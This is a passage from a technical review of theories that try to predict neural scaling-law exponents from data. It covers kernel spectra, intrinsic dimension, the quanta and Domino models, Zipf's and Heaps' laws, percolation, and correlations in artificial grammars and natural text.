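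To predict the exponents, they computed the kernel's similarity scores between all pairs of images in a large sample, found the eigenvectors of that matrix, and measured how much of the labels lay along each one. This gave $t = 1.36$ for MNIST and $t = 1.07$ for CIFAR-10, so the predicted exponents were 0.36 and 0.07. These are in the right order, and both are within about 0.04 of the measured values. For CIFAR-10, however, even this small difference matters, because halving the error takes about 20,000 times as many images with an exponent of 0.07 and about 1,000 times as many with 0.1. These multiples are rough because the measured exponents are rounded.

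The prediction used the images and their labels but no test errors from a trained model, so one could make it before training. This saves little work, though, because finding the eigenvectors takes about as much work as solving the regression.

Spigler and colleagues also related the exponent to dimension. If MNIST's dimension were its number of pixels, 784, then in their theory an exponent of 0.4 would require an implausibly smooth target function, with about 157 continuous derivatives. From the distances between neighbouring images, they estimated effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. At those dimensions, about three derivatives are enough for MNIST and fewer than two for CIFAR-10.

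The 2020 theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts the whole learning curve, including its height. For 8,000 MNIST images, the predicted curve matched both kernel regression and a neural network of finite width. They computed the spectrum and the target's coefficients from all 8,000 images and labels, including those used for testing. The match therefore confirms the mathematics but does not show that a small sample would be enough to predict the curve.

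Their artificial data were drawn evenly from all directions in 20 dimensions. The spectrum has steps instead of following a smooth power law, because many directions share one eigenvalue. With a Gaussian kernel, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210, the numbers of directions on the first two steps.

### When the exponent depends on the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a variance-limited regime, where the scaling exponent is 1 regardless of the data, from a resolution-limited regime, where the exponent depends on the data.

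As a small network trains on more data, its loss approaches the best value that a network of its size can reach. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between the sample and the full distribution. The variance of these differences falls as $1/D$, where $D$ is the dataset size, so the gap also falls as $1/D$. A similar argument shows that when the dataset is small and the network grows wider, the gap to the infinitely wide network falls as one over the width. The number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of the width, so the exponent in terms of parameters is one half.

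Bahri and colleagues checked this with networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and with networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide on 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 across several image datasets, architectures and loss functions. These exponents describe the gap to the limit for one network size or one dataset, not the excess loss above the floor.

In the resolution-limited regime, one resource is effectively unlimited and the other determines how finely the model can represent the target. The exponents are typically between 0 and 1. In practice, large networks are closer to this regime, so it is the one that matters for forecasting.

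Bahri and colleagues also explained how a data manifold of dimension $d$ produces a power-law spectrum. Consider functions on a space that wraps around in $d$ directions. One can build any such function from waves, and the number of waves with frequency up to $m$ grows as $m^d$. If we list the waves from low to high frequency, the $k$-th one has a frequency of about $k^{1/d}$. A kernel with $r$ continuous derivatives cannot contain much of the high frequencies: its coefficients must fall at least as fast as $m^{-(d+r)}$. Substituting $m = k^{1/d}$ gives

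$$\lambda_k \lesssim k^{-(1 + r/d)}$$

If the eigenvalues fall no faster than this limit requires, then $s = 1 + r/d$, and the data exponent for a randomly mixed target is $s - 1 = r/d$. This exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the argument based on dividing the manifold into cells, and $r = 4$ gives the same $4/d$.

In experiments with fixed random features on shrunken MNIST images, $s - 1$ matched both the data exponent and the exponent for the number of features. The targets were random mixtures of the features, as the theory assumes. Bahri and colleagues describe the relation between exponent and dimension as less clear for ordinary networks trained on real labels.

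Two further experiments suggest that the data exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories did not visibly change the exponent, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. This is encouraging for forecasting from unlabelled data. However, the exponent also rose with the network's width up to a point, so it depended on more than the images.

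### When parameters and data both limit the loss

Maloney and colleagues solved a model in which both resources are finite. Each data point has $M$ hidden features, whose variances fall as $k^{-s}$, and the target is a random mixture of all of them. The learner sees only $N$ random combinations of the hidden features and fits a linear regression to $D$ examples. With the best penalty on large weights, and with $M$ much larger than $N$ and $D$, the loss is close to

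$$L = L_0\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}\right)^{s-1}$$

Both exponents equal $s - 1$. If the number of examples is fixed while $N$ grows, the loss falls and then levels off, because the regression can't learn more directions than it has examples. The best strategy is to increase $N$ and $D$ in proportion. This agrees roughly with the refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which are nearly equal and so also favour growing both together.

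The formula adds the two shortages and then raises the sum to a power, whereas the Chinchilla formula raises each to a power before adding them. It is a special case of the Skaling law, which Videau and colleagues fitted to language models. The Skaling law reduces to this formula when there is no floor, the inner exponents are 1 and $k = s - 1$. When $s - 1$ is below 1, this formula gives the interaction between parameters and data that they observed.

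A finite number of hidden features changes the result. For $N$ and $D$ below $M$, the loss becomes

$$L = L_0\left[\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}\right)^{s-1} - \left(\frac{1}{M}\right)^{s-1}\right]$$

In simulations with $M = 1{,}000$, no noise, and a learner with more than 1,000 features, the loss fell abruptly to zero when the number of examples, $D$, reached 1,000, because the regression then had enough equations to determine every hidden coefficient. With noisy labels, the loss continued to fall beyond that point, in proportion to $1/D$ regardless of the spectrum.

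This kind of break would be hard to foresee because the extra term is a constant, and anyone fitting a curve to smaller runs would absorb it into the estimate of the loss floor. Maloney and colleagues suggested fitting $M$ for language and noted that language models had not yet shown such a break.

The number of raw coordinates does not determine $M$. A random layer of ReLU units extends the power law in CIFAR-10's spectrum beyond the 3,072 pixel directions. A linear layer can't do this, because it only recombines existing directions.

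In the same model, the intrinsic dimension and the spectrum can predict different exponents. Neighbour distances in the simulated data gave an intrinsic dimension $d$ of about $12/(s-1)$, whatever the value of $M$. Sharma and Kaplan's formula $4/d$ would then give only a third of the true exponent. This is consistent with their claim that $4/d$ is a minimum, since a linear target is simpler than a generic function.

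### Networks that learn their features

In all these theories the features stay fixed while the model learns how to weight them. The main objection to applying them to large neural networks is that these networks also change their features during training. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments, fully trained networks had much larger exponents on real images than models with fixed features. Real labels behaved roughly like a random mixture of the features under only two of the four kernels they compared, one derived from a trained network's features and the other the fixed kernel of Myrtle-10, a convolutional architecture, which can be computed before training. So this assumption, which would allow a forecast from the spectrum alone, can hold without feature learning, but it depends on the choice of kernel.

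Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, added feature learning to a solvable model. Their network starts with the features of a fixed kernel and gradually strengthens the useful ones. It trains on fresh examples at each step, so the exponent for training time acts as a data exponent. With fixed features, that exponent is $h = (t-1)/s$. With feature learning it becomes

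$$\frac{2h}{1+h} \quad \text{if } h < 1, \qquad h \quad \text{if } h \geq 1$$

In the earlier example, where $s = 1.5$ and $t = 1.4$, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.27 to 0.42. The exponent nearly doubles for very hard tasks, where $h$ is near zero, and does not change for easy ones. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually count as hard. The exponent for model size remains $t - 1$, or 0.4 in the example, because the network can only reweight the features it starts with.

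This answers part of the objection, because the new exponent still depends only on the initial kernel and the target, which are both available before training. In many of their tests on nonlinear networks, predictions from the initial kernel described the loss accurately. But deep networks can do more than reweight their initial features, and Bordelon and colleagues say a predictive theory for them is still missing.

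A model with a different kind of feature learning weakens the case for predicting exponents from the input spectrum. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied inputs that vary equally in all $d$ directions, so the covariance spectrum is flat and only the target follows a power law. A fixed-feature regression does not learn any direction before another in this setting, and its loss barely falls until $D$ is comparable to $d$.

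One of their networks multiplies each input coordinate by two trainable weights. Penalising the squares of these weights during training makes the network equivalent to the LASSO, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero and keeps large ones. The network can therefore find the target's important directions by itself. With noisy labels and a light penalty, its excess loss falls with a data exponent of $1 - 1/t$ while $D$ is far below $d$. For $t = 3$ this is 0.67. With a stronger fixed penalty, the exponent can be 1.33. With a light penalty, the exponent is 1 once $D$ is far above $d$. A second network, which squares its units' inputs, has the same exponents if one counts $D/d$ examples instead of $D$.

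Defilippis and colleagues derived these results by extending equations beyond the range where mathematicians have proved them, though simulations closely matched the results. If large networks behave similarly, a forecaster needs to know the structure of the target, and the covariance of the inputs could be misleading.

Another concern is that a network's nonlinear layers might destroy a power law in its inputs. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that one random layer preserves it under certain conditions. The data and weights must be Gaussian, $s$ must exceed 1, and the activation function must be a polynomial. For a polynomial of degree $p$, the eigenvalues of the layer's outputs fall as

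$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(k+1)}{k}\right)^{s}$$

over nearly the whole spectrum. The logarithm changes the curve slowly and leaves the exponent $s$ intact as $k$ becomes very large. The theorem does not cover ReLUs or trained weights, but Paquette and colleagues also measured how CIFAR-10's spectrum changed on its way through trained networks. The last column below adds the data exponent that a randomly mixed target would give.

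| Where the spectrum was measured | $s$ | $s - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Last layer, ResNet-20 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Last layer, convolutional network | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| Last layer, fully connected network | 1.53 | 0.53 |

The spectra remain close to power laws, and $s$ changes by at most 13%. But the predicted exponent depends on $s - 1$, which rises by about half between the images and the last layer of the fully connected network. The logarithm in the theorem also matters at realistic sizes. For artificial data with $s = 1.31$, polynomial layers gave fitted values of $s$ between 1.06 and 1.17, which would lower $s - 1$ from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. A layer can therefore preserve the power law in theory and still change the predicted exponent too much for the forecast to be useful.

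### Language models

None of these works predicts a large language model's exponent from a measured text spectrum. Maloney and colleagues' spectrum of Wikipedia comes closest to the necessary measurement, but it describes GPT-2's embeddings of single tokens, while predicting the next token depends on long passages. It also gives only $s$. Measuring $t$ requires knowing how the true next-token probabilities lie along the spectrum's directions, and nobody knows those probabilities for natural text. The formulas also apply to squared error rather than the log-probability loss of language models.

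Computing the neural tangent kernel of a large model on a large text collection is not feasible either. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation to find which part of the kernel's spectrum a model is learning from. At any point in training, the size of the gradients gives the average eigenvalue, as a share of the total, of the directions currently reducing the loss. In language models of the Llama 2 design, trained on a collection of simple stories called SimpleStories, this average fell during training and reached lower values in larger models, as one would expect if scale lets a model learn further into the tail. Models with frozen features stalled earlier. The measurement supports the spectral picture for language, but it requires gradients from a model in training, so it cannot provide the exponent beforehand.

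## Predicting exponents from Zipf's law and the frequency of skills

Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. In a typical English text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Similar laws describe many other collections, including the positions that recur in board games. Word frequencies are much easier to measure than a kernel's spectrum, because counting words doesn't require choosing a kernel or training a network. If models learn common things before rare ones, such frequencies might determine how fast the loss falls.

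### Learning an item by seeing it once

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed one of the simplest learners that could produce a power-law learning curve. It memorises the label of each item in its training data, such as the grammatical class of a word, so it answers correctly on every item it has seen and wrongly on every new one. If item $k$ has probability $p_k$, the chance that it is missing from $D$ training examples and is then drawn as the test item is $p_k(1-p_k)^D$. The expected error is the sum of these chances over all items.

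Suppose that $p_k$ falls as $k^{-(a+1)}$ for some positive $a$. After $D$ examples, the learner has probably seen the items with probabilities above $1/D$, which are roughly the $D^{1/(a+1)}$ most common ones. The items beyond rank $n$ have a total probability proportional to $n^{-a}$, so

$$\text{error} \propto \left(D^{1/(a+1)}\right)^{-a} = D^{-a/(a+1)}$$

With $a = 1$, the learner knows about 10 items after 100 examples and about 100 items after 10,000, and its error falls to a tenth of what it was. The data exponent is therefore 0.5, compared with only 0.09 when $a = 0.1$.

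An exponent below 1 requires a long tail of rare items. If there are finitely many equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is 1, which is larger than in most experiments with neural networks. Label noise adds a loss floor and a term that shrinks quickly, but it does not change the exponent that comes from the tail.

Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but not perfectly, because more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The larger problem is that word frequencies fall roughly as $1/k$, which makes both $a$ and the predicted exponent close to zero. The formula breaks down at $a = 0$ because the frequencies of an infinite list of words would add up to infinity. Word frequencies would have to fall much more steeply than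 they do, with $a$ at about 0.59, to give the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37.

### From words to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced words with quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill such as a fact or the ability to add two numbers. They assumed that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law. The frequencies of skills can differ from those of words, so $a$ need not be close to zero.

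Let $p_k \propto k^{-(a+1)}$ be the share of tokens whose prediction depends on quantum $k$. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. If a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its excess loss comes from all the others:

$$\text{excess loss} \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-a}$$

Two further assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then $n$ is proportional to $N$. If a model needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it learns satisfies $D p_n = \tau$, so $n$ is proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(a+1)}$. Therefore

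$$a_N = a, \qquad a_D = \frac{a}{a+1}$$

The data exponent is smaller because a rare quantum takes more text to learn than a common one but no more parameters. With $a = 0.35$, halving the excess loss requires learning about 7 times as many quanta, which takes about 7 times the parameters. The rarest of these quanta is about 14 times rarer than the rarest one learned before, so learning it takes about 14 times the data.

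The exponents do not depend much on the simplest assumptions about loss. For example, a model that lacks a quantum might instead guess tokens by their overall frequency, so its loss would be higher on rarer quanta. This multiplies the excess loss by a logarithmic factor but leaves the exponent the same at large scale.

The quanta model may also help explain the interaction between parameters and data in the Skaling law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits at the level of quanta by setting $1/n$ to the sum of a term for model size and a term for the amount of unique data. The excess loss is this sum raised to the power $a$, which has the same form as the Skaling law. However, the quanta model does not determine this formula, because it only fixes what happens when one of the two resources is plentiful.

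### A task made of 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which the quanta are known. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is switched on to select a subtask, followed by 100 random bits. Each subtask is assigned three of the random bits, and the network must compute whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The frequency of the $k$th most common subtask is proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $a = 0.4$.

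They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, however, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. The smooth curve was an average over hundreds of these drops, so abilities can appear suddenly even when the overall loss falls smoothly. One might forecast when an ability will appear from how often it is needed in the training data.

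The theory predicted the exponents less accurately than the general picture. For training steps, it predicts the same exponent as for data, which is 0.29 when $a = 0.4$, but the measured value was 0.45. The theory assumes that the time to learn a subtask is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the experiment, the time was proportional to the frequency to the power $-0.81$, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. Correcting for this would raise the predicted exponent to about 0.35, which explains less than half of the difference.

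When Michaud and colleagues varied $a$, the parameter exponent was lower than predicted for small $a$ and higher than predicted for large $a$. The data exponent was higher than predicted for small $a$, perhaps because they stopped each run when its average loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted subtasks the network learned later, the number learned grew with the data about as predicted. So even when the data have exactly the structure the theory requires, details of training can change the exponent substantially.

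### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first measured the losses of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of natural text. A line fitted to six of the seven models gave a parameter exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the line. If $a = 0.083$, the frequencies of the quanta should follow a power law in rank with a slope of $-1.08$.

To estimate the frequencies of skills, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looks for groups of tokens that a model predicts in the same way. It uses 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, predicted correctly and confidently. The gradient of the loss on each token shows how a small change to each parameter would affect that prediction. If two gradients point in similar directions, the model is probably using some of the same parameters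 for both predictions. A clustering algorithm groups the tokens by the similarity of their gradients.

Many clusters corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The plot of cluster size against rank had a slope of about $-1.24$ between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with $-1.08$. When they applied the method to the artificial task, where the true slope was $-1.4$, it gave about $-1.1$. This error of 0.3 is larger than the difference between $-1.24$ and $-1.08$ that they were trying to explain.

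The measured slope of $-1.24 \pm 0.2$ allows any $a$ between 0.04 and 0.44. It is therefore too imprecise to favor either 0.083, the exponent from a fit without a loss floor, or 0.35, the refitted Chinchilla exponent. The second is the fairer comparison for a theory of excess loss, and the slope it implies, $-1.35$, is closer to the measured value.

The choice of tokens is another limitation, because the smallest model already predicted all 10,000 well. The clusters therefore show mainly skills a small model can learn, but improvement with scale depends on the rarer skills it has not learned. The method also requires a trained model, so it does not measure the frequencies independently of training.

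There is also little direct evidence that language models learn in discrete steps. The loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of these tokens draws on many quanta. But if a token can depend on any number of quanta, almost any loss curve for a single token is compatible with the theory. Michaud and colleagues also say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

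The relation between the two exponents is a clearer test because it does not require finding any quanta. Havrilla and Liao's formulas imply the same relation, and the refitted Chinchilla exponents contradict it. The predicted data exponent of 0.26 is nearly five standard errors below the fitted one. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the relation.

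### How the optimizer changes the prediction

One possible explanation is that models learn rare skills faster than the theory assumes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to improve rapidly on it just after it finished learning the common one.

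They traced this to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a network's parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task ten times rarer produces changes ten times smaller. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign and moves every parameter by the same amount. The common task determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rare task then determines them, and the network learns it just as fast. The widely used Adam optimizer behaves somewhere between these two.

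In their Domino model, the network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills is then proportional to the number of training steps, and so to the amount of fresh text. This gives

$$a_N = a_D = a$$

which fits the refitted exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 much better than the original relation does. But the Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, and this is not true of a power law beyond the first few ranks. With $a = 0.35$, the 100th skill is only about 1% more common than the 101st. In experiments on the 500-subtask parity problem, the best settings of Adam gave exponents that tended to be between the predictions of the quanta model and the Domino model.

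Liu and colleagues also proposed a Geometry model, in which every skill corresponds to a random direction in parameter space. The network improves at a skill by moving its parameters in that direction. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap and progress on one skill can help or harm another. Simulations with 1,000 skills whose frequencies fall as $1/k$, like those of words, gave a parameter exponent of about 0.34. The quanta and Domino models give an exponent of zero in this case.

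This prediction is very near the Chinchilla value and starts from the familiar form of Zipf's law. However, nobody has shown that the skills behind language have the same frequencies as words. A frequency of $1/k$ works only for a finite list, so the forecaster would have to know how many skills there are. In the simulations, the loss dropped suddenly at about 600 parameters, as the network approached the size at which it could learn all 1,000 skills.

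### From Zipf's law to the entropy of text

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2026) derives a limit on scaling exponents without assuming that networks learn skills in a particular order. It links Zipf's law to vocabulary growth, then to the entropy of text, and finally to the loss of any model trained on that text.

Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in the first $t$ tokens of a text grows roughly as $t^\beta$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If the frequency of the $k$-th most common word falls as $k^{-(a+1)}$ and words appear independently, then $\beta = 1/(a+1)$, because the words seen in the first $t$ tokens are roughly those with frequencies above $1/t$.

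Hilberg's hypothesis is a similar statement about entropy, the total uncertainty in a passage. If every token added the same amount of uncertainty $h$, a passage of $t$ tokens would have an entropy of $ht$. Hilberg's hypothesis adds a part that grows more slowly than the length of the passage:

$$H(t) \approx ht + A\,t^\beta$$

The first term corresponds to the loss floor, and the second to what a reader can gradually learn from the text. The $t$-th token increases the second term by an amount proportional to $t^{\beta-1}$, so each new token adds less than the one before. An ideal predictor that had read $D$ tokens would therefore have an excess loss proportional to $D^{-(1-\beta)}$.

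To connect vocabulary to entropy, Dębowski uses an artificial text called a Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number that identifies a fact and a yes-or-no answer that never changes for that fact. The reader gains one bit of new information from the first token about a fact and none from later ones. The total new information therefore grows at the same rate as the number of distinct facts mentioned, which follows Heaps' law if the numbers follow Zipf's law. With $\beta = 1/(a+1)$, the data exponent $1-\beta$ equals $a/(a+1)$, as in Hutter's model. Dębowski notes that Hutter analysed a version of this process, as did Michaud and colleagues.

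The theorems cover more general texts than this example, but each step has its own conditions. Deriving a minimum rate of vocabulary growth from Zipf's law requires that a word's appearance not make it too likely to return soon. Words in real text come in bursts, which may weaken the result. The step from vocabulary to entropy requires that the text can be split into references and facts, and that every fact adds at least a fixed amount of information. The last step, from entropy to loss, applies to almost any text. It treats a model's size as a limit on the information it can hold and treats training compute similarly, though Dębowski considers the treatment of compute harder to justify.

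The result is a pair of upper limits on the exponents:

$$a_D \leq 1-\beta, \qquad a_N \leq \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

Sharma and Kaplan's $4/d$ is a minimum exponent, so the two approaches could in principle bound an exponent from both sides. Researchers can estimate $\beta$ with only text and a compression program, so they could make this prediction without training a neural network. Compressing large text collections in many languages gives a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which limits the data exponent to 0.2 and the parameter exponent to 0.25.

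The theorem concerns the loss above the entropy rate $h$, so these values should be compared with exponents like the refitted Chinchilla ones, which exceed both limits. Dębowski instead compares them with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, which are below both limits.

Either language does not meet the theorem's conditions or the estimate of $\beta$ is too high. The estimate is plausibly too high because a compression program has to learn the language from the text it compresses, and its slow learning adds to the apparent entropy, which could raise the estimate. Hilberg's original estimate of 0.5, based on passages of at most about 100 characters, would allow exponents of up to 0.5 and 1. The theorem also concerns the hardest choice of test passage, while researchers usually measure an average. Zipf's law does not settle the value of $\beta$ either. For texts the length of a novel, simple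 estimates put the Zipf exponent near 1, which would make $\beta$ about 1, but vocabulary grows with a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

### Why skills might follow a power law

The theories so far assume a power law in the data. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tried to derive one from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed links join points into clusters. In Brill's model, data points lie on a grid with many dimensions, and a link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each cluster is a separate task to learn, such as writing Python code or choosing chess moves.

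The structure of the data depends on the share of neighbours that are linked. Below a critical threshold, the data form many separate clusters, which act as quanta. Above it, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and a model has to learn a single function on a manifold. Brill's model therefore includes both the quanta theory and Sharma and Kaplan's theory as special cases.

At the threshold, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as a power of $s$. In percolation theory, this power is $5/2$ in six or more dimensions, regardless of the details of the grid. Brill derives from this that cluster size falls with rank $k$ as $k^{-2}$, so $a = 1$ and the data exponent is 0.5. The result should be similar below the threshold, though the largest clusters are rarer there.

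This step depends on how one defines rank. Brill makes a cluster's rank proportional to the share of data points in clusters at least as large, whereas Zipf's law normally uses the number of such clusters. With the usual definition, the same distribution gives cluster sizes that fall as $k^{-2/3}$. This makes $a$ negative, so the quanta formulas no longer apply.

The predicted exponent for parameters also depends on how parameters are converted to degrees of freedom. It is 1 if each parameter counts as one independent degree of freedom, and 0.39 for models shaped like Chinchilla if the degrees of freedom grow only with the width of the network. The second value is close to the observed 0.35, but Brill leaves open which conversion is right.

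| Theory | What it starts from | $a_N$ | $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | $a$ = 0.35, taken from the observed $a_N$ | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Domino model | $a$ = 0.35, taken from the observed $a_N$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Dębowski | $\beta$ = 0.8, from compressed text | at most 0.25 | at most 0.20 |
| Brill | percolation theory | 1 or 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Refitted Chinchilla exponents | training runs | 0.35 | 0.37 |

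Brill suggests that language models might still become more efficient and approach the predicted data exponent of 0.5. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because any smaller exponent could mean current models are not yet optimal. Tests on simulated clusters matched the theory well, but they used a form of nearest-neighbour regression rather than neural networks and did not involve language. The theory also predicts the same exponents for all high-dimensional data at the threshold, so it cannot explain why models improve faster on one such dataset than on another.

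### Grammars in which Zipf's law does not set the exponent

The most direct evidence against using word frequencies comes from artificial languages. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) generated sequences from a multi-level grammar. A label at the top expands into a group of symbols, each of which expands into a group of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the tokens. Each symbol can expand in several ways, called rules. At one level, they made rule frequencies follow Zipf's law, falling with rank $k$ as $k^{-(a+1)}$. They kept the rules at the other levels equally likely.

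One task was to recover the label from the tokens. When all rules are equally likely, a network makes little progress until it has enough examples, then learns almost everything at once. When the rules' frequencies follow Zipf's law, it learns the common rules first, and its error eventually falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$. Convolutional networks matched this prediction for several values of $a$. Hutter's learner has the same exponent, but the networks could not have been memorising whole inputs, because there are far too many possible sequences.

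The other task was to predict the last token from the ones before it, as a language model does. Here, the frequencies of the rules do not affect the exponent. In one grammar, each symbol expands into two others, and each level has 32 symbols with 8 rules for each. To use one more level of the grammar, a model needs about $8^2 = 64$ times as many examples, because the correlations that reveal this level are weaker. Using that level reduces the excess loss to about a quarter. The exponent is therefore

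$$a_D = \frac{\log 4}{\log 64} = \frac{1}{3}$$

for any value of $a$. The quanta formula would give 0.5 for $a = 1$ and 0.09 for $a = 0.1$. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on this grammar with rule frequencies ranging from equal to completely concentrated on one rule, and the long-run slopes agreed with their prediction.

Zipf's law still affected the loss floor and the details of each curve. It also controlled the first stage of learning, when a model memorises which tokens appear together. One-layer transformers trained on a grammar with a single level approached their best loss as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$. An experiment that covered only this stage could therefore seem to confirm the quanta formula but lead to a poor forecast for larger datasets.

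These grammars are much simpler than natural language. Their trees always have the same shape, and a symbol's expansion never depends on its context. Only one level had Zipfian rules, although Cagnetta and colleagues expect the same result if every level does. A modified quanta model might also work, since Michaud and colleagues suggested that some quanta could depend on others. But in these grammars, a model learns the higher levels later because their effect on the next token is harder to detect, and the frequency of a skill is not enough to predict when the model will learn them. The timing depends on how quickly correlations weaken between tokens that are farther apart, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measures in real text.

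## Predicting exponents from correlations and entropy in text

The correlation between tokens in a text weakens as the distance between them grows. In a small sample, only the strong correlations between close neighbours can be distinguished from chance. A larger sample also reveals weaker correlations between tokens farther apart, so a model trained on more text may improve mainly because it can use more of the preceding context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós, Surya Ganguli and Matthieu Wyart, uses this idea to derive a formula for the data exponent. The paper builds on earlier studies of artificial grammars, whose correlations one can calculate directly from the rules.

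### Correlations in artificial grammars

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied these grammars with all rules equally likely. Cagnetta and colleagues later introduced Zipf's law into them. In the grammar with 32 symbols per level and 8 rules per symbol, two tokens in the same pair share a parent and are strongly correlated. Tokens farther apart share only a higher ancestor, and each extra level adds a random choice of rule on each side, which weakens the correlation by a factor of 8.

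The random error in a correlation estimated from $D$ sequences is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$, which is why each further level takes 64 times as many sequences. By this calculation, a model needs about 340 sequences to use the preceding token in its prediction, 22,000 to use the last three tokens, and 1.4 million to use the last seven.

Transformers trained on such sequences improved in steps near these sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context window, the number of preceding tokens a model can read, the loss followed the early steps and then stopped falling. The later improvements therefore came from using more distant tokens.

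A model could not get this far by memorising sequences, because the grammar can produce about $10^{15}$ different runs of 16 tokens, and a model needs only about 90 million training sequences to use runs of that length. All the pairs one hidden symbol can produce have the same correlations with the token to be predicted, so a model can treat them as synonyms, replace each pair with a single symbol, and repeat the process one level up. Trained convolutional networks behaved as if they did this. Once the training set passed each predicted threshold, swapping one expansion of a hidden symbol for another made almost no difference to the networks' deeper layers. Nobody has proved that gradient descent must learn to do this.

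Cagnetta and Wyart also trained small transformers on Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, both split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell as the distance to the power $-1.4$, which implies that doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. Models with short context windows stopped improving at dataset sizes consistent with this rule. But the rule did not predict how fast the loss fell before that point, so they took that exponent from the measured losses. Predicting it also requires knowing how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token.

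### Deriving the exponent

For each distance $n$, the 2026 theory uses a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The entry is the frequency with which the second token follows the first at distance $n$, minus the frequency expected if the two were independent. If one token makes up 1% of a text and another 2%, chance alone would produce the pair at 0.02% of positions. If the pair actually appears at 0.05%, the entry is 0.0003. The matrix's largest singular value measures its strongest pattern of association, and the theory assumes this value falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

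With $D$ training tokens, the sampling error in the matrix is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The prediction horizon $n^*$ is the distance at which the strongest correlation is only as large as this error:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so } n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The value of a longer horizon depends on the conditional entropy $H_n$, the uncertainty that remains about the next token for a reader who knows the previous $n$ tokens. The theory assumes that $H_n$ approaches its limit $H_\infty$, which is the loss floor, as a power law with exponent $\gamma$. This has the same form as Hilberg's hypothesis, in which a $\beta$ of 0.8 from compressed text corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.2. If a model uses everything within its horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is $H_{n^*}$, and

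$$\text{excess loss} \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad \text{so } a_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

In the grammar with 32 symbols and 8 rules, each doubling of the distance divides the correlation by 8 and the excess entropy by 4, so $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$. The formula then gives $2/6 = 1/3$, which matches the exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues derived.

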